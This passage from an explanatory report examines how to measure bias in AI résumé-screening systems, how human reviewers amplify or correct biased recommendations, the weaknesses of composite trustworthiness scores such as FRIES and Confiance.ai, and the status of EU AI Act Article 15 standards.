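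Paired prompts come closer to real use. The evaluator gives the model the same résumé many times, changing only the name, and compares the scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a version with no name. One model, Gemini-fast, gave an underqualified résumé lower scores with a black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Claude-fast gave a well-qualified résumé for a human resources job higher scores with a male or female name than with no name. DeepSeek-fast raised its scores for that résumé only when the name was female.

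A comparison between groups would miss a penalty that applies equally to all of them, but the penalty would still matter if some applicants withheld their names. The differences between résumés also make a test with one résumé a poor guide to others. A model that gave every applicant the same score would pass any paired test but be useless for hiring.

The effect on applicants also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose résumé scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and names from one group lower them by 2 points. If equal numbers apply from each group and the employer interviews half of all applicants, the ratio of selection rates is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. If an employer uses the same scores to interview only the top tenth, the rates are 8.3% and 11.7%, and the ratio falls to 0.70, which fails the rule.

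Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had three openly available models rank résumés by how closely each matched a job description, then selected the top tenth. The résumés signalled race through names and membership of student and community groups. White candidates made up 61% to 84% of those selected, depending on the type of job and whether the other candidates were black, Asian or Hispanic.

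A system that does well on standard fairness measures may not do well in tests that use matched applications. In a 2026 study, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared equal on standard measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, in which employers receive matched applications from fictitious candidates. A low bias score on a question set is even weaker evidence, because answering a question about mathematics is a different task from ranking applicants. An employer learns more by running paired résumés through the system it will use, at its own cut-off.

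### How reviewers can add or remove bias

When people make the final decision, even a perfect test of the software covers only the recommendations. If *r* is the share of a group that the software recommends, *a* the share of those recommendations that reviewers accept, and *b* the share of the remaining applicants whom they select anyway, the group's final selection rate is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

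Both *a* and *b* can differ between groups. The table gives three examples with 100 applicants in each group.

| What reviewers change in the first group | Recommended | Selected | Ratio before review | Ratio after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 10 recommended applicants | 40 and 40 | 30 and 40 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Add 10 applicants | 30 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Replace 10 recommended applicants with 10 others | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

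In the first example, an audit of the software would find no problem, although the final decisions fail the four-fifths rule. In the second, an audit would find a problem with the software, although the reviewers had corrected its effect. In the third, selection rates are equal throughout, but if the software assessed those 20 people correctly, the reviewers rejected ten suitable applicants from the first group and chose ten unsuitable ones. Only a comparison of error rates could detect these errors.

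### An experiment with biased hiring advice

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether people would correct a biased system or copy it. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, two were black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded decisions that included him. Each remaining decision therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

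Participants made the first decision without advice. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate level came from the ranking test with real models. Some participants saw the same bias in reverse.

The second column below gives the predicted probability that participants chose two white candidates for a high-status job, such as construction manager. The last column converts that probability into a ratio of selection rates (the lower divided by the higher).

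| Advice | Chose two white candidates | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75.0% | 0.71 |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90.4% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| Severely favours the other group | 9.3% | 0.57 |

Without advice, people treated the groups almost equally. With moderately biased advice, they favoured white candidates about as often as the system did. They departed from severely biased advice a little more, but still followed it about 90% of the time. The ratio could not fall below 0.50, because everyone had to choose at least one candidate from each group.

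People who thought the recommendations were of poor quality still followed them to a large extent. Among those who considered them unimportant, severe advice changed choices by an average of only 4% when it fitted racial stereotypes about the status of the job, but by 49.3% when it went against them. This analysis was exploratory, so the gap needs confirmation, but it shows why evaluators should measure reliance separately for each group that the advice favours.

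Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates seemed to raise the selection of those who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Neither people's hiring experience nor their test scores helped to predict their choices.

The study's design made the advice unusually easy to accept. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following a recommendation did not mean choosing a weaker candidate and was a reasonable way to break a tie. Each participant also saw only two biased sets of recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern. A recruiter who has seen hundreds might notice a pattern, or might no longer be checking for one. The résumés were fictitious, and all the main candidates had men's names. Caliskan, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington (2025) that real hiring data are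 almost impossible to obtain.

The researchers argue in a Brookings article that policies calling for a human in the loop do not deal with this problem. The experiment supports this claim for reviewers who see a few similar candidates at a time and have little other information. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who can see the system's record across many decisions. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias.

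### Where to measure bias

If a system acts alone, its outputs are the decisions. An auditor can compare selection rates between groups at the cut-off in use, along with the rate of whichever type of error harms the people concerned more. If a person supervises the system, the auditor also needs the share of errors that the supervisor catches in each group, because a supervisor who corrects more mistakes for one group creates a difference in the final decisions that isn't in the outputs. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) developed a software monitor that alerts a supervisor when an individual applicant's score may be unfair.

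An advising system needs calibration within groups, so that reviewers can interpret a score of 0.7 the same way for every applicant. But equal selection rates or error rates matter most in the final decisions. The auditor should compare those decisions with the ones the same reviewers would make unaided. If they would have selected 25 people from the first group and 40 from the second, a ratio of 0.63, then a ratio of 0.75 with the software is an improvement, even though the decisions are less equal than the software's recommendations, which were perfectly equal.

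Comparing only final selection rates can also miss a pattern in whom reviewers reject. Final totals of 30 and 40 out of 100 could easily be due to chance. But in the first example, the reviewers rejected 10 of the 40 people recommended from one group and none of the 40 from the other. If they had chosen the ten at random, all ten would have come from the same group only about one time in a thousand. An employer that records both the recommendation and the decision can detect this pattern, then read the ten files to see whether the reviewers had a good reason.

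## Combining measurements into one score, and what standards ask for

An employer that has tested its screening software for errors, robustness and bias, and has studied how recruiters use it, ends up with a dozen numbers in different units, such as percentages, ratios and minutes. A board that has to approve the software may ask for just one number. A composite score combines several measurements into one number, but it depends on choices that the measurements don't determine.

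### Putting attributes on one scale

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical uses such as aviation, divides the work into four steps. As Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, describe them, the evaluator chooses attributes and arranges them in a tree, finds an indicator for each, converts every indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the results. The tree has four main branches:

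- technology, such as accuracy, robustness and safety
- interaction, such as usability and explainability
- ethics, such as fairness and privacy
- outside intermediaries, such as auditors and certifiers

The method used to convert the indicators can change the result a great deal. The clinic's X-ray software was right on 94.5% of films, which could become a score of 0.945. If the clinic decides that 0 should mean random guessing, the same result becomes 0.89. If 0 means the 90% accuracy of a program that labels every film healthy, it becomes 0.45.

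Some of the programme's indicators have this problem. Its score for the correctness of a data value is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance from the real value. An error of one kilogram scores 0.5, but the same error expressed as 1,000 grams scores about 0.001. The timeliness score is calculated by dividing the data's age by its shelf life, subtracting the result from 1, and raising the difference to a power that experts choose. Data halfway through their shelf life score 0.5 if the experts choose 1 and 0.25 if they choose 2. Mattioli and colleagues recommend building each scale from stakeholders' judgements of how satisfactory different results are. This makes the scale meaningful to those stakeholders, but other stakeholders might have drawn it differently.

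### The mean, the minimum and hard limits

Suppose a system scores 0.95 each on accuracy, robustness and fairness but only 0.35 on safety. The table compares it with two other systems. The hard limit in the last column is a safety score of at least 0.75.

| System | Three other attributes | Safety | Mean | Minimum | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.95 each | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 | Fails |
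| Even | 0.80 each | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Passes |
| Weak | 0.35 each | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Fails |

The mean makes the uneven system look as good as the even one. The minimum exposes the safety problem, but it gives the uneven system the same score as one that is bad at everything. It also lets the least reliable test determine the result, as happened with the meal planner in NIST's index. A hard limit prevents good scores elsewhere from offsetting a bad one, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. But someone has to justify the limit, and a system that scores 0.76 may pass only because of sampling error.

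Giving safety more weight helps less than one might expect. If safety has weight *w* and the other attributes share the rest, the uneven system scores 0.95 − 0.6*w*, which falls below 0.50 only when safety has more than three quarters of the total weight.

A weighted sum also assumes that attributes don't interact, whereas high accuracy may be worth little in a system that is unsafe. Mattioli and colleagues suggest the Choquet integral, which assigns a weight to every group of attributes as well as to each single one. For the uneven system it equals

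0.35 + 0.60 × *m*,

where *m* is the weight of the three strong attributes as a group. If *m* is 0.75, the result is the mean, 0.80. If *m* is 0, it is the minimum, 0.35. An evaluator who thinks that the three are worth little without safety might set *m* at 0.2, for a score of 0.47. The drawback is that four attributes then need 14 weights, one for each single attribute, pair and group of three. In 2023 the programme's method of combining scores was still "work in progress", and Mattioli and colleagues illustrated some of the indicators without testing an overall score.

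### A score from expert ratings

In *Benchmarking Trust*, Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues propose the FRIES Trust Score, which produces an overall number. The name stands for fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank the ways a product might fail.

For each of the five aspects, a rater picks one to three risks from a list, such as "The model's decision-making process is not transparent". The rater scores each risk from 0 to 10 on how unlikely it is, how little harm it would do and how easily someone would detect it, so higher is always better. A risk's score is the cube root of the product of these three ratings, and an aspect's score is the average over its risks. The total score is a weighted average of the aspects, each of which counts for 20% unless the rater changes the weights.

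In the paper's worked example, the rater gives the risk of adversarial attacks 7, 4 and 5. The risk's score is the cube root of their product, 140, which is 5.19. A second robustness risk scores 6.60, and the average for robustness is 5.89. The total over all five aspects is 5.06.

Ten machine-learning researchers and users applied the method to three datasets and three models.

| Dataset or model | Average score |
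|---|---|
| LARa, recordings of warehouse workers' movements | 6.89 |
| YOLO, an object detector | 5.81 |
| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | 5.05 |
| GoogleNet, an image classifier | 4.42 |
| GPT-3, a language model | 3.19 |
| DukeMTMC, video of pedestrians | 3.12 |

The ranking is plausible because Duke University researchers had filmed the pedestrians in DukeMTMC without their knowledge, and the dataset has since been withdrawn. Individual ratings varied more than you would expect from the averages. For DukeMTMC, Rutinowski and colleagues report a range for the middle of the group that starts at 0, yet two participants gave the dataset a 5. Ratings of YOLO's safety covered almost the whole scale. Participants also found it hard to tell a 4 from a 5.

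Rutinowski and colleagues treat agreement between raters as a sign that the score is reliable, but raters can also agree because they have all heard the same criticism of a well-known dataset. The researchers didn't compare the scores with how often the models failed in use, so their experiment can't show whether a model with a 6 deserves more trust than one with a 4.

The method's rule for the worst risks is also unclear. According to the text, a critical 0 on any aspect means that nobody should trust the model or dataset as a whole, but the published algorithm sets only that aspect to 0. With equal weights, a model with a 0 for safety and a 9 for everything else would then score 7.2, higher than anything in the experiment.

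### Grading the evidence instead

A buyer may also want to know how good the evidence behind a score is. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) grades that evidence on five dimensions, from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). A system reaches a level only if it meets all of that level's criteria, and the maturity model gives no overall number.

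The team, mostly from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked through two examples. One was ChatGPT with GPT-4, answering questions on nuclear science for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. The other was PhaseNet, a neural network that detects the arrival of earthquake waves. The team assessed PhaseNet on Italian data.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
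|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT got only a 2 for performance because the evidence came from general science benchmarks rather than from nuclear questions. PhaseNet got a 3 because its developers had measured its performance on the task itself and estimated the uncertainty (it found 80% of the wave arrivals, plus or minus five percentage points). A level 3 means that someone has measured performance properly. A system whose measured performance is bad could also get a 3, so a reader needs the results as well as the levels.

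Averaging the levels would give a score of 2.0 for ChatGPT and 1.6 for PhaseNet, but those averages would mean little because the levels are ranks, and the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 3 to 4. The two examples show only that experts can fill in the table. Steinmetz and colleagues did not test whether people who see it rely on a system more appropriately.

The maturity model is nevertheless the only one of these proposals that calls for measurements of people using the system. Level 4 for performance requires measuring how well users do their own task with it, and level 4 for transparency requires tests with users. Confiance.ai's tree includes usability and human control, but the 2023 paper gives no indicator of what users do. In FRIES, experts estimate how easily someone would detect a failure, but nobody measures whether users detect failures, so the X-ray software would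 get the same score whether doctors corrected most of its errors or none.

### What a single number can hide

Evaluators can't work out from test results how much accuracy is worth a given loss of fairness, so the weights have to come from somebody's preferences. If the weights in the FRIES example add up to 1 and each is at least 0.1 (the smallest value the method allows), the total can range from 4.4 to 5.4, depending on which aspect the rater considers most important. A patient and a hospital manager could both choose sensible weights and still disagree about which product is better.

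Strong results can also offset unacceptable ones in a combined score. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards organisation, defines 18 metrics for data, including completeness, timeliness and label quality. ETSI applied eight of them to 32,561 records from the 1994 US census that researchers use to train models to predict income.

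| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% |
| Uniqueness | 99.93% |
| Consistency | 100% |
| Label quality | 100% |
| Coverage | 100% |
| Representation bias | ratio of 0.36 |
| Anonymity | 100% risk of re-identification |
| Confidentiality | 0% |

ETSI does not combine these results. An equal-weight mean would be 67%, counting the ratio as 36% and the anonymity result as 0. A reader who saw only that figure would not know the data fail completely on privacy. ETSI recommends weights that suit the use, with more on bias and anonymity for data about people and more on reliability and timeliness for industrial sensors. Yet its "integrity" score is an equal-weight mean of completeness, accuracy and consistency.

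The name of a metric can mislead as well. ETSI introduces representation bias as whether a race or gender is over- or under-represented, but the formula divides the share of women with high incomes (10.9%) by the share of men with high incomes (30.6%). This ratio does not reflect the fact that women make up only a third of the records. Deleting nine tenths of the women's records at random would leave it about the same.

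ETSI also gives simulated engine data 100% for accuracy because every reading falls within a plausible range, although a plausible reading can still be wrong. FRIES defines safety as protecting models and data from unauthorised access, so a self-driving car could score well on safety and still hit pedestrians. Once such results are averaged, a reader can no longer see what they measured.

A composite score also gives developers a target. The developer of the uneven system could raise its mean from 0.80 to 0.84 by improving safety from 0.35 to 0.50, or by bringing the other three attributes from 0.95 to 1.00. If the second option takes less work, the developer has an incentive to leave the safety problem alone. A developer who rates its own product with FRIES can even raise the score without improving the product. In the worked example, robustness would have scored 5.19 if adversarial attacks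 were the only risk listed, and adding a second, milder risk raised the score to 5.89. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the risks and the weights before the tests begin.

### The case for a summary

Defenders of summaries reply that people who have to decide can't work with a pile of test reports. Steinmetz and colleagues argue that existing frameworks are lengthy papers, which are hard to use when developing or choosing a system. Mattioli and colleagues start from the fact that criteria conflict, so choosing one system over another means accepting less of something. A committee that refuses to calculate a score still weighs accuracy against fairness, but outsiders can't see how. A published formula at least lets critics change the weights and check whether the ranking holds.

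This is a good argument for using a composite score to rank acceptable systems, but a weaker one for using it to decide whether a system is acceptable. A hospital could first reject any product that misses a limit on safety or on missed diagnoses, then rank the rest by a weighted mean and publish the separate results alongside the mean. A radar chart, with one axis for each attribute, shows these results together, although Mattioli and colleagues note that it doesn't show how the attributes affect each other.

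### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act does not ask for a composite score. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must also:

- state the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use
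- make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people
- reduce the risk that a system which keeps learning will learn from its own biased outputs
- protect it against attacks such as tampering with the training data

Article 15 sets no pass mark and names no metric. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's introductory text, says that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The article's duty to declare levels and metrics covers accuracy but not robustness. A provider might declare that X-ray software is 94.5% accurate without mentioning that it misses one ill patient in ten, unless a standard or an authority treats the false negative rate as a relevant metric too. Neither Article 15 nor Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to measure how well the person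 and the system perform together.

Article 15 was postponed on the same timetable as Article 14 and will first apply on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that late standards were one reason for the postponement.

### Where the European standards stand

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards that should make "appropriate" more concrete. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will check each standard against the Act. If it then lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

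The standards closest to Article 15 are in the prEN 18229 series, where "prEN" marks a draft. The parts have been renumbered, so older descriptions can be misleading. In the plan given in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's project list, part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed part 1 as logging, part 2 as transparency and part 3 as human oversight. Accuracy and robustness are now parts 4 and 5, separate projects that both began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN. DIN's current entry for part 2 still has the old title, but its summary describes transparency.

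Accuracy and robustness, the two parts that matter most for Article 15, are therefore the furthest behind. The public enquiry on human oversight ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, while accuracy and robustness had only just become separate projects. Those two projects had 16 months left before the first deadline, including the time needed for the Commission's review. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as not specific to any sector, so the standard is unlikely to specify how many tuberculosis cases X-ray software may miss.

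To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary procedure that lets a draft AI standard skip the formal vote if its public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then not addressed until the next version, so a first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, a quality management standard, as published in 2026. It lists other standards, on bias, datasets, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision, as still in development. ETSI's 18 data metrics are not yet binding specifications. ETSI recommends turning the definitions into a formal specification and developing standard test procedures, which would let two laboratories check the same dataset in the same way.
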